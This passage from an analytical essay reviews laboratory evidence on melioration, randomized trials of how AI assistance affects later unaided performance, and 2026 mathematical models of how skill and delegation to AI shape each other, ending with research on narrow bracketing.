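When Sims and colleagues fed the model each student's history up to choice 400, it rated the strategy that was actually best as the worst for about half of them. The students' next choices also followed the evidence they had. Those whose results led the model to rate maximizing higher went on to maximize more, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the session. When the model played the game itself, it ended up favouring the tempting button, although it was designed only to win as much as possible in the long run.

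When it chose between the two buttons at random, the model needed more than 20,000 choices to learn that maximizing works better, which would take a person nearly 24 hours in the laboratory. Choosing the better button three times out of four did not help. The occasional tempting choice then won almost every time, because the good choices around it had raised the odds, so the tempting button looked even better. Staying with one button for several choices in a row did help. A player who repeated the previous choice 75% of the time could learn the rules fairly well in about the 800 choices the students had.

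This is a strong reply to anyone who calls meliorators irrational, but it doesn't cover every experiment. The figure of 20,000 choices applies to a game in which luck obscures the effect of each choice. In the time versions of 1986 and 1993, every press brought a payment and the wait depended strictly on the last few choices, yet people meliorated more there than almost anywhere else. Players with the strong hint knew which side slowed everything down, and most still chose it on a good share of turns. Sims and colleagues also concede that people might outperform their model, because human learners tend to expect straight-line relationships and that expectation is correct in this game.

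Even if they are right about all of it, the players still end up with less money than they could have had. The argument about delegation is that people fail to count certain effects, which can be true even if the failure isn't stupid. An analyst who reasonably infers from months of good results that handing over one more task will help her may end up at the same delegation level as one who never thought about it. She would deserve less blame, but she would also need a different remedy, because telling her to be less short-sighted is useless if her evidence is misleading.

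### What melioration predicts, and for whom

Staddon objected that melioration is poorly defined, and the two-key task shows why this matters. A player might spend five minutes on the tempting key and then five on the other. If she compares two neighbouring presses, the tempting key is two seconds faster. If she compares the two five-minute stretches, she finds waits of about six seconds on the tempting key and four on the other, and she correctly prefers the other. In both cases she picks the key that has had the shorter waits so far. Whether that rule leads her to meliorate or to maximize depends on how far back she looks, which the theory doesn't specify.

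The objection weakens melioration as an explanation but not the main observation, because experimenters can count the coins a player lost without knowing how she compared the keys. The alternatives also have problems. Sims and colleagues describe attempts, including Staddon's, to rescue rational choice by assuming that people maximize something other than their total reward. They reply that if this "something" may ignore most of the future, rational choice is hard to distinguish from melioration.

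Horner and Staddon's ratio invariance is a rival to melioration as a theory of how pigeons choose. An abstract on Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* compares the two theories in five kinds of experiment. Neither easily explains all the results, but ratio invariance seems to describe pigeons' choices better when rewards come by chance, and an animal that follows it is less likely to fall into traps.

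Staddon (2020) cautions that an orderly result in laboratory work of this kind may reflect the constraints of the procedure more than the nature of the animal, and suggests that the matching law may be an example. For people, the two-key task is a peculiar procedure. It offers two options, one of which the player should abandon completely, and Neth and colleagues suspect that people dislike doing that. All their participants were eager to learn the best strategy afterwards, so they had not lost interest. They may have kept trying both options because continued exploration is useful in most places outside a laboratory.

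### From under a minute to several months

Delegating to AI resembles the conditions in which people meliorated most. When the analyst hands over a check, she immediately notices the quarter of an hour she saves. Any loss of skill builds up over months, and she has no on-screen measure of how well she would now do the check herself. The outcome of each delegated task depends partly on luck, which makes a slow decline harder to see. She also doesn't know her delegation level unless she keeps a tally.

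In the time version of the task, ten choices lasted about 50 seconds, and a window of four weeks is almost 50,000 times as long. Longer windows made people meliorate more in the laboratory, but comparing windows of 3, 6, 10 and 20 choices does not establish what happens over a month or a year. Melioration could be stronger over such periods because the effect is spread even more thinly, or weaker because someone with months to think can take notes, try two weeks without the system, or hear from a colleague that her reports have become careless.

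People outside the laboratory also get help from others. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as the nine-to-five day and three meals a day exist partly because our choices tend to go wrong when we make them one by one. They add that we see other people's bad habits more clearly than our own. Comparable customs for using AI have had little time to develop. Many users have heard that skills fade without practice, so they are roughly in the position of the medium-hint group. They know there may be an effect but not how large it is, and each day's experience favours the quicker option.

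The nearest evidence about a real skill concerns typing. Neth and colleagues describe a study by Yechiam, Erev and others (2003) of people who had trained extensively in touch-typing. After the training, when they had documents to produce, they tended to go back to looking at the keys, which was faster at the time but slower in the long run. Neth and colleagues thought software could have a similar effect, and mentioned spell checkers that might weaken spelling and phones that save people from remembering numbers, but they had no data on either.

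Applying the laboratory results to AI is therefore an extrapolation. The results make it plausible that people would overlook a slow loss of skill, but they can't show that using AI causes one. Testing for that requires trials in which people work with an AI system and then without it.

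## What AI use does to later unaided performance

Trials of this kind now measure *unaided performance*, meaning how well people do a task without the AI. In the invented example, the analyst's own work fell in value from 8 to 5 as she delegated more. If real people do just as well without AI after using it, that part of the example is wrong, and a primrose path is much less likely.

Someone can do badly without AI for different reasons:

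- *Loss*: she had the skill, and it declined because she stopped using it.
- *Non-acquisition*: she never learned the skill, because AI did the work she would have learned it from.
- *Reduced effort*: she can still do the task, but tries less hard just after the help disappears.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for losing a skill, "never-skilling" for never acquiring one, and "mis-skilling" for learning a flawed skill that looks like the real one.

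After AI takes over the checking, an analyst who has checked figures for ten years can lose the skill, and a trainee who joins later may never learn it. Either of them might also rush a tedious check on the first morning without the system, then return to normal within hours.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomized trials with adults in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who never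 had it. They also skipped more problems.

The 17-point gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group, but similar people in the AI group could stay in by copying answers. In total, exclusions reduced the control group from 163 people to 120, but the AI group only from 191 to 185.

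The second trial therefore tested everyone on easy fractions before anyone had AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. It also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant. The gap shrank to 6 points. The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI use | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI use | Skipped, never had AI |
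|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second trial.

The gap could come from reduced effort or from the control group having just warmed up on a dozen unaided problems, but not from lost skill, since nobody forgets fractions in fifteen minutes. The skipped problems help a little to distinguish the two explanations. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each trial. The other half could come from missed practice, or from people who typed in an answer without trying hard. A second test the next day would help, because reduced effort should have worn off by then. But Liu and colleagues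 tested people only right after removing the assistant, so they don't know how long the effect lasts.

The effect also seems to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant. Someone in a hurry to finish might ask for answers, and might also have given up early without AI.

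Liu and colleagues suggest that people put in less effort because doing a task alone starts to feel slow and tiring when AI can finish it in seconds. This would make the next handover more attractive. In the example, each handover would then lower H, the value of the analyst's own work, even if her skill stayed the same. The trials are consistent with this idea but didn't test it.

### Learning less while getting more done

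The largest trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in which a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without aids. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others could also use a plain chat version of GPT-4, and a third set used a tutor version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

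Pupils with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group on the exam. The 17% loss was only about five points out of 100, because the control group averaged 32 on the exam, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

When the researchers asked plain GPT-4 for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, but they attribute most of the harm to pupils letting it do their thinking rather than to its errors. The harm looks like non-acquisition. Pupils might also have tried less hard on an exam that came straight after the practice, but it counted towards their grades, so they had more reason to persist than Liu's participants, whose pay didn't depend on their answers.

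Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The programs required Trio, a Python library that none of the participants had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished the programs only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

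The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This matters for A, the value of delegated work, as well as for H, because a programmer who can't see why code fails is worse at supervising an AI that writes it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current coding agent would probably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with such tools, since they would no longer have to think about what to ask.

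The researchers also watched recordings of how people worked. Four programmers just pasted in the AI's code and scored 39%. Two others also had the AI write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and they scored 86%. Another four delegated step by step, asking a question or two during the first task and eventually letting the AI write all the code. They averaged 35%, largely because they had learned nothing from the second task. These scores are only suggestive, because the groups were so small and the programmers chose their own way of working.

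In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested people before and after the period of AI use, so they could see whether anyone got worse. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, and then alone again. The "AI" was only a button that revealed the right place for one object. A correct puzzle earned one point, and each press of the button deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no button.

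All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without the button, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. If the difference is real, people with cheap help learned less rather than lost skill they already had. But the evidence for a difference is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). Two in five of the people who had the button never pressed it, which makes any effect harder to detect.

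Wu and colleagues found that, among individuals, the share of time spent thinking before asking for help predicted how much someone improved, while the number of requests did not. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes before requesting help also gets practice. But the researchers did not assign people to think longer, so those who did may have been keener learners to begin with.

### Losing a skill one already has

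We can infer little about the analyst from these trials, because she could already check figures well in January. To understand her case, we need evidence that using AI erodes skills people already have, and there is much less of that.

The main example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors' adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Tsim and colleagues class this as deskilling.

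AI use may well have eroded the doctors' skill, but the study wasn't randomized. It compares unaided examinations from before and after AI was introduced. Doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the rest. They may also have been busier in the later period. Even if AI caused the decline, the reason could be reduced effort. Doctors used to AI searching with them might look less carefully when it is off, yet still be able to spot an adenoma when they try. The detection rate alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

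Yao reports a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some patent lawyers AI for drafting and later set a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better on this task than the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of their scores were either good or poor, which Autor and colleagues take as a sign that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Three months may be too short for an experienced lawyer to lose much skill, but this randomized comparison of people at work found no loss where the colonoscopy study would lead one to expect it.

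*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is often cited here, but it is weak evidence that AI use harms later unaided performance. The researchers used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while people wrote essays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the study as "initial evidence" that people who write with a language model have significantly lower brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different areas is linked. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies limited by small samples.

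The more basic problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that lower connectivity during assisted writing doesn't show that people will write worse next month without the chatbot. People who let a chatbot write part of an essay are doing less of the writing, so it would be surprising if their brains worked just as hard. The paper calls the effect "cognitive debt", but showing a debt requires measuring how well people later write without the chatbot.

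### Uses that leave people better off

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a test with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given none, and help written by human tutors did not do significantly better than ChatGPT's. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2024) replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions in a randomized trial in four high-school classes. Pupils who used GPT-4 gained more in grammar, but with so few classes, one unusual class could change the result.

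These findings don't contradict the trials above, because a tutor that explains a problem leaves the pupil to solve the next one, so the pupil hasn't handed over the work. Neither had the chess players in a 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Yao cites. Training with chess computers raised their ratings by roughly 11 points a year, but the computer replaced the opponent, and the players still had to find their own moves.

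The results in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) are harder to explain away. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay in supervised sessions, some with AI tools and some without. They took tests without AI immediately afterwards and again a week later. Those who had used AI learned more, even though nobody had redesigned the tools to protect learning.

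A likely reason is that they used the time they saved to read and search more. They spent about as long on the task as the others, but 10% less of their time on drafting. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told the programmers in their study to finish as fast as they could. So delegating the same work to AI might harm later performance if people use the saved time to finish early, but improve it if they use that time to study something else. However, students who had used AI also broke the ban on it more often during the test, which could have raised some scores if the researchers missed any cases.

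Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre workers who used an AI assistant. Yao notes that when the assistant was down, these workers still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, though people also get faster with experience, and speed is only part of the job.

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and may show both kinds of use. It follows 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The site does not record who used AI, so Yao looks for traces of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice showed these traces one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, around 6% of the average gain. This would be non-acquisition, since they still improved, but more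 slowly.

Among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI, the AI-like practice pattern was not clearly linked to slower progress. For newer programmers who reached the university contest, a shift towards this pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who practise with it. But strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, so the pattern could partly reflect skill among elite users. The timing of the shift in how people practised also doesn't closely match the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI coding tool.

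### Whether people notice

A decline in unaided performance is an internality only if people haven't knowingly accepted it, so it matters whether they notice it. In surveys after the sessions, both groups of Turkish pupils who had used AI judged its effects too favourably. Those who had used plain GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, although they had. Those who had used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they had not.

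In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had worked without AI rated their learning higher on a seven-point scale than those who had used it. Programmers may be better judges of their own learning than teenagers, but the survey came after a quiz that could have shown them how much they didn't know, and people rarely take such a quiz at work.

She does see her output with AI, but it is a poor guide to her skill. Wu and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone. The predictions were too high for those who had used help and too low for those who had not. The participants did not make these predictions themselves, but anyone who judges her skill by her recent results would make the same mistake.

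People are also bad at rating their own performance when no AI is involved. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients and 95–98% overestimated how well they had done. They also cite findings that people who rely more on AI catch fewer of its errors without becoming any less confident.

An employer can't easily see the decline either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show what they do with skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but only in small groups. Whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale is therefore still an open question, and the paper does not claim that it is.

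People who notice a decline afterwards may not have considered it beforehand, and none of these trials asked people how they expected a request for help to affect their later performance. The puzzle experiment comes closest to testing this. Cheap help cost 1.5 cents a press, and the final phase, without help, paid 18 cents for each correct puzzle, so participants had a small financial reason to keep practising. People with cheap help pressed the button twice as often as those with expensive help (6.7 times on average against 3.3, again with weak significance), and they improved less.

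A meliorator would behave like this, but so would someone who knew what he was giving up and didn't mind losing a few cents. The hints that Herrnstein and colleagues gave their players suggest a way to distinguish the two. An experimenter could tell people, before they press the button, how much slower they are likely to be without it, and see whether they press it less.

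## Models in which reliance and skill change each other

In the invented example with A(d) and H(d), payoffs depended only on how much the analyst had recently delegated. Real skill changes more slowly, and it also affects how much a person wants to delegate next, so skill and delegation can each change the other. Three groups of researchers published mathematical models of skill and AI use in 2026. In all three, using AI can leave people producing less than they would have without it, but the models differ in whether this requires anyone to make a mistake.

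### Two rules for skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks and gives a share d of them to AI. The learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect performance. The AI's skill, a, is a fixed number on the same scale. Work done at skill θ has a loss of (1 − θ)², so a skill of 0.5 loses 0.25 and a skill of 0.9 loses only 0.01. If θ′ and d′ are the rates at which skill and delegation change over time, the model is

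θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − d)(1 − θ) − Δdθ]

d′ = κd(1 − d)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − d)(1 − θ) is learning, which comes only from tasks the learner does alone and slows as they approach perfection. The term Δdθ is the decay that comes with delegating, and Δ sets its strength. In the second equation, delegation rises while the AI's loss is smaller than the learner's and falls while it is larger. The parameter κ sets how quickly people respond. The factors θ(1 − θ) and d(1 − d) keep θ and d between 0 and 1.

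The second equation is melioration in continuous time, with Herrnstein's μ equal to zero because the equation has no term for the effect of delegating on θ. Huang and Vishnoi derive the rule by letting reliance drift towards the lower current loss, and they don't connect it to melioration or cite Herrnstein.

### One end state or two

If an employer fixes delegation at d = 0.3 and Δ = 2, learning and decay balance when 0.7(1 − θ) = 0.6θ, so skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Skill reaches that level whether the worker starts below it as a beginner or above it as an expert. Each fixed d has only one such level, (1 − d)/(1 − d + Δd).

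When delegation can adapt and the AI has skill 0.5, there are two stable end states. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. Between them is an equilibrium at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3. Delegation stays constant there because the learner is exactly as good as the AI, and skill stays constant because learning offsets decay. This equilibrium is a *saddle*, which means that almost any small change in skill or delegation sends the learner toward one of the two end states.

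A boundary line through the saddle divides the possible starting points into two sets. Each set leads to a different end state and is called that state's *basin of attraction*. Where people end up therefore depends on where they began, which Huang and Vishnoi call path dependence.

Two hypothetical learners both start at skill 0.4, with κ = 3, the value that Huang and Vishnoi use in their figures. One starts by delegating 20% of their tasks and the other 30%. The AI is better than both, so both delegate more, but their skill also rises for a while. The first learner overtakes the AI when delegating about a quarter of their tasks, then gradually stops using it. The second learner's skill peaks at about 0.43, when they delegate about 40% of their tasks. That leaves too little practice to keep improving, so their skill then falls and delegation rises until the AI does everything. Early on, the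 second learner would have had no reason to worry, because their skill was rising too.

Beginners can delegate much less without losing their skill. At skill 0.1 the boundary is about 2%, and anyone who delegates more ends with no skill.

The boundary also determines what happens when an employer lifts a fixed rule. People held at 30% delegation have a skill of 0.54, which is higher than the AI's, so they would start delegating less. At 40%, skill settles at 0.43, and people would start delegating more once the rule was lifted.

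### Better AI makes the slide likelier and less costly

A better AI enlarges the set of starting points that end in low skill. Delegation keeps rising until the learner overtakes the AI, which takes longer when the AI is better, and the learner practices less in the meantime. With an AI of skill 0.8, the saddle moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 1/9. The learner who started at 20% and reached full skill alongside the weaker AI would now end up delegating everything. Huang and Vishnoi prove that every starting point lies on the boundary for some level of AI skill.

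They also prove that any learner who starts below the AI's level eventually does worse than if they had never used it. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that an unaided learner keeps improving towards perfection, while the AI stays below it. Once the unaided learner has passed the AI, anyone who still delegates part of their work is bound to do worse than the unaided learner.

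How much this matters depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an unaided learner takes a year to get from skill 0.4 to 0.5. The table compares never using AI with delegating everything from the first day, and adds up the losses over time without discounting.

| AI skill | Loss when AI does everything | Years until the unaided learner matches the AI | Years until practising has paid off overall |
|---|---|---|---|
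| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 140 | over 12,000 |

Delegating everything to the weakest AI is a mistake that becomes apparent within two years. With the strongest AI, practising would not produce a net gain within anyone's lifetime, so a person who cared only about results would be right to delegate. So as AI improves, more people lose the skill, but losing it lowers their performance less.

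If AI exceeded the best that any human could reach, the second end state would disappear. Delegation would always rise, and everyone would end with no skill but better results than without AI. There would be no boundary, path dependence or long-run loss in results. Losing the skill would still matter if people valued it for its own sake or needed it as a fallback.

### When delegated work still needs the delegator

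The learner who went from skill 0.4 to full delegation ended better off than they began, so they were not on a primrose path. Their loss was 0.36 when they worked alone at the start, and it is 0.25 with the AI of skill 0.5 doing everything. They did miss the chance to become better than the AI. As long as an expert is better than the AI, the rule makes them delegate less. An expert could therefore end worse off than they began only if they already delegate so much that their skill drops below the AI's before they have cut back.

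This is because the AI's results in the main model don't depend on who uses it. In the analyst's example, A fell along with H because she gave worse instructions and missed more errors. Huang and Vishnoi also study a version in which delegated work depends partly on the user's skill. If the user's skill and the AI's count equally, a learner of skill 0.4 with an AI of skill 0.5 performs at 0.45. This beats working alone, so the learner delegates more. A learner who begins by delegating half of their tasks loses skill from the outset and ends at full delegation with a performance of 0.25. This is a primrose path, because the AI looked like the better choice at every point, yet the learner's loss rose from 0.36 to 0.56.

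Even a perfect AI would not prevent the long-run harm. With equal weights, a person with no skill would reach a performance of only 0.5 with a perfect AI, while the unaided learner still approaches 1. Whether the harm persists as AI improves therefore depends heavily on how much the person delegating still affects the results. This probably varies a lot between tasks. Translating a routine email requires little from the user, but deciding what to report to the board requires a lot.

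Another variant drops the assumption that people learn nothing from delegated work. If they learn by studying the AI's output, and this learning is half as strong as skill decay, skill under full delegation settles at a third of the AI's level instead of zero. The two basins remain in this variant, in simulations with random noise in how people judge the AI, and in a version with two separate skills.

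### Measuring the boundary and moving it

Huang and Vishnoi call their model stylized and have not fitted it to data from real learners, but they describe how to estimate it and give a synthetic example. A researcher would follow people over many periods, record what share of tasks they delegate, and infer their skill from their losses on unaided tasks. The researcher would infer the AI's skill from its losses when it works alone, and estimate Δ and κ from the changes between periods. Because people choose which tasks to do themselves, the unaided tasks should include some that the researcher picks at random. The model would predict that people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary diverge over time. Most of the trials of unaided performance can't test this prediction, because they tested people only once after they had used AI.

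Huang and Vishnoi propose three interventions that would shift the boundary. In the first, learners react more strongly to evidence that the AI does worse than they do, for example twice as strongly. This helps people who start above the AI's level. But the equations imply that it does nothing for people who start below it, because they see no such evidence until they overtake the AI. This second group includes beginners, who are most at risk.

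The second adds a penalty to each delegated task to represent the future value of skill. This works roughly like a higher μ, except that the penalty is a fixed amount rather than a share of the actual effect. Even a penalty of 0.11 makes an AI of skill 0.5 look like one of skill 0.4, and the learner who started at skill 0.4 and 30% delegation would then reach full skill.

The third is a penalty for AI-written work that a teacher detects. In their version, detection raises the loss on a piece of work by an AI of skill 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.5. The teacher would have to catch 44% of such work to discourage delegation as much as the charge of 0.11 does. An employer who wants people to use AI would have no reason to impose such a penalty.

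### The augmentation trap

Huang and Vishnoi's learner goes wrong by ignoring an internality. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) instead model a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill and sets the worker's level of AI use to maximize discounted output.

Output is (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u, where S is the worker's skill and u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1. The first term is the worker's own contribution and the second is the AI's. α is what the AI adds regardless of the worker's skill, β is how much its contribution depends on that skill, and γ is how quickly further use becomes less valuable. Skill gradually moves towards (1 − u) times the worker's full potential, so someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

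The decision-maker may knowingly choose a path that ends in lower output than before AI, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. It becomes an *augmentation trap* only if the worker's lifetime welfare, discounted at the worker's own rate, falls below what it would have been without AI. They show that an informed worker who chooses for herself and values skill only for its effect on her output can't fall into the trap, since she could have decided not to use AI.

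It can happen if a manager makes the decision. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay three years and has a discount rate of 33% with a worker who plans for ten years and has a discount rate of 10%. The manager collects the early gains and leaves before most of the worker's skill has gone. Their equations can also be used to work out what a meliorating worker would do, although Caosun and Aral don't consider one. In the table below, a fully skilled worker produces 100 without AI, α, β and γ are all 1, and the gap between a worker's skill and its new level closes at a rate of 30% a year.

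| | Informed worker decides | Short-term manager decides | Meliorating worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Output at first | 111 | 119 | 125 |
| Output in the long run | 98 | 93 | 75 |
| Years until output falls below 100 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Value to the worker (no AI = 100) | 101.6 | 99.7 | 87.5 |

The informed worker ends up slightly less productive than before but is still glad to have used AI. The manager's choice barely puts the same worker in the trap. The meliorator does far worse than either, even though her interests don't conflict with anyone's. The numbers are illustrative, and a manager with a shorter horizon would do more damage. But they show that ignoring the effect on skill can harm a worker more than having a boss who cares little about it.

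The manager may also ignore what skill is worth to the worker outside the job. Caosun and Aral's example is a software engineer in a city with many employers, whose ability to code lets her change jobs. Even if the manager is as patient as she is and chooses 12.5%, she falls into the trap if the private value to her of each unit of skill is more than a sixth of what that unit produces at work.

Explaining the effect on skill might help a meliorator, as hints helped some of Herrnstein's players, but it wouldn't change what the manager does, because he already knows about it. Caosun and Aral suggest judging managers partly on how the skills of the people they supervised develop over several years.

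### Two basins again

Caosun and Aral also find two end states when β is below 1, meaning that AI helps unskilled workers more than skilled ones. In their example, potential skill is 5 and the dividing line is a skill level of 1.67. Workers below the line come to rely on AI completely and lose all their skill, while workers above it reach their full potential. The April 2026 version of the paper presents this as the result of an optimal policy. If that were right, path dependence could arise without a mistake or a conflict of interest.

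But the illustration doesn't support this. With the paper's own numbers, a worker with no skill who relies fully on AI produces 1.5 a year forever, which is worth 15 at a discount rate of 10%. If she never used AI, she would learn, and her output would be worth 25. No informed decision-maker with that discount rate would choose the first path. The equations give the figure of 1.67 for someone who puts no value on future skill, so the illustration describes melioration. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), which extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff, notes that Caosun and Aral have since revised their paper, and a later version may handle this differently.

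Independently of that illustration, Caosun and Aral also identify a region where AI alone produces more than the worker ever could and complete automation permanently raises output. They concede that their model omits new skills people might gain from working with AI, which could make even a steady-state loss worthwhile.

### Lower output without a mistake

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets workers choose how hard to work, which the other two models do not. Workers weigh the output they get from effort against the burden of exerting it, and AI does some of the work that would otherwise require effort.

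One way help from AI can reduce productivity is by leading people to make less effort, which is how they build skill. At any given skill level, more help raises output. But people who try less are less likely to reach higher levels, so average productivity can fall in the long run. If AI is also unreliable and people differ in how well they handle its failures, the workforce can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

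In the other way, which doesn't involve skill, AI either helps or fails, and workers must decide how hard to try before they know which. As the AI's help becomes more valuable, they try less and are less prepared when it fails. The average result can then get worse, as in this invented example. Let an input of x units produce x − x²/200 units of output, and suppose the worker values avoiding one unit of effort as much as 0.2 units of output. Without AI, the worker's best choice is 80 units of effort, which produce 48. Now add an AI that contributes 40 units of input half of the time and nothing otherwise. The best choice falls to 60 units of effort. Output is 50 when the AI works and 42 when it fails, so it averages 46.

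The worker has made no mistake. She now subtracts 12 for effort instead of 16, which leaves her with 34 instead of 32. Her employer, who receives the output without bearing the effort, gets less than before. This is the reverse of the augmentation trap, in which the manager gains from heavier AI use and the worker loses later. When skill changes as well, the worker may also lose, since Aouad and colleagues report that most of their findings hold on a measure of welfare too. They report that most also hold for workers who look ahead, so a fall in productivity after people start using AI is not enough to show that anyone was short-sighted.

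## Narrow bracketing, or judging each handover on its own

An analyst who knows all the effects of each handover can still delegate too much if she judges the handovers one at a time and never adds up their effects. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) calls this *narrow bracketing*. Broad bracketing means considering the consequences of all the choices together. The paper reviews research on many kinds of decision and concludes that broad bracketing generally leaves people better off, but that people often fail to do it even when they could.

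### Two choices that go wrong together

In the standard demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to read two choices and then make both.

- In one, people chose between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
- In the other, they chose between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

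According to Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, 73% of the participants chose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give the same chances but make both outcomes $10 better, with a win of $250 or a loss of $750, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A and D.

D is the same gamble as B with every outcome lowered by $1,000. B is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes the certain $240 instead gives up $10 to avoid the risk. D loses $750 on average, the same as the certain loss in C, so avoiding the risk by choosing C costs nothing. But people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they might escape a loss. Most of them therefore give up the $10 for certainty in the first choice but gamble in the second, where certainty costs nothing.

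Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in London for real money, with £2.40 in place of $240 and the other amounts scaled down to match. Of 53 people, 28% chose A and D. Another 45 people saw the four possible combinations with the sums already done, and none chose A and D. In a survey of the general US population, with the original amounts but no real payments, 66% chose A and D when the choices were separate and 6% when they were combined. More educated people did not do significantly better.

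In another of their examples, half of the survey respondents chose the worse combination when they made the two choices separately, but 29% still chose it when it was shown next to the better one. Separate presentation therefore can't fully explain the bad choices in this example. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the 29%.

They also prove that such a pair exists for any narrow bracketer whose willingness to pay to avoid a risk changes at all with the amounts she could win or lose. That condition covers nearly everyone, but the proof doesn't show how often people meet such pairs outside a laboratory.

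### Inferring how people bracket

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people made about 89% of the decisions narrowly. The estimate assumes that everybody has the same taste for risk. Also, someone who doesn't choose A and D might still be a narrow bracketer with unusual tastes. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that avoid both problems.

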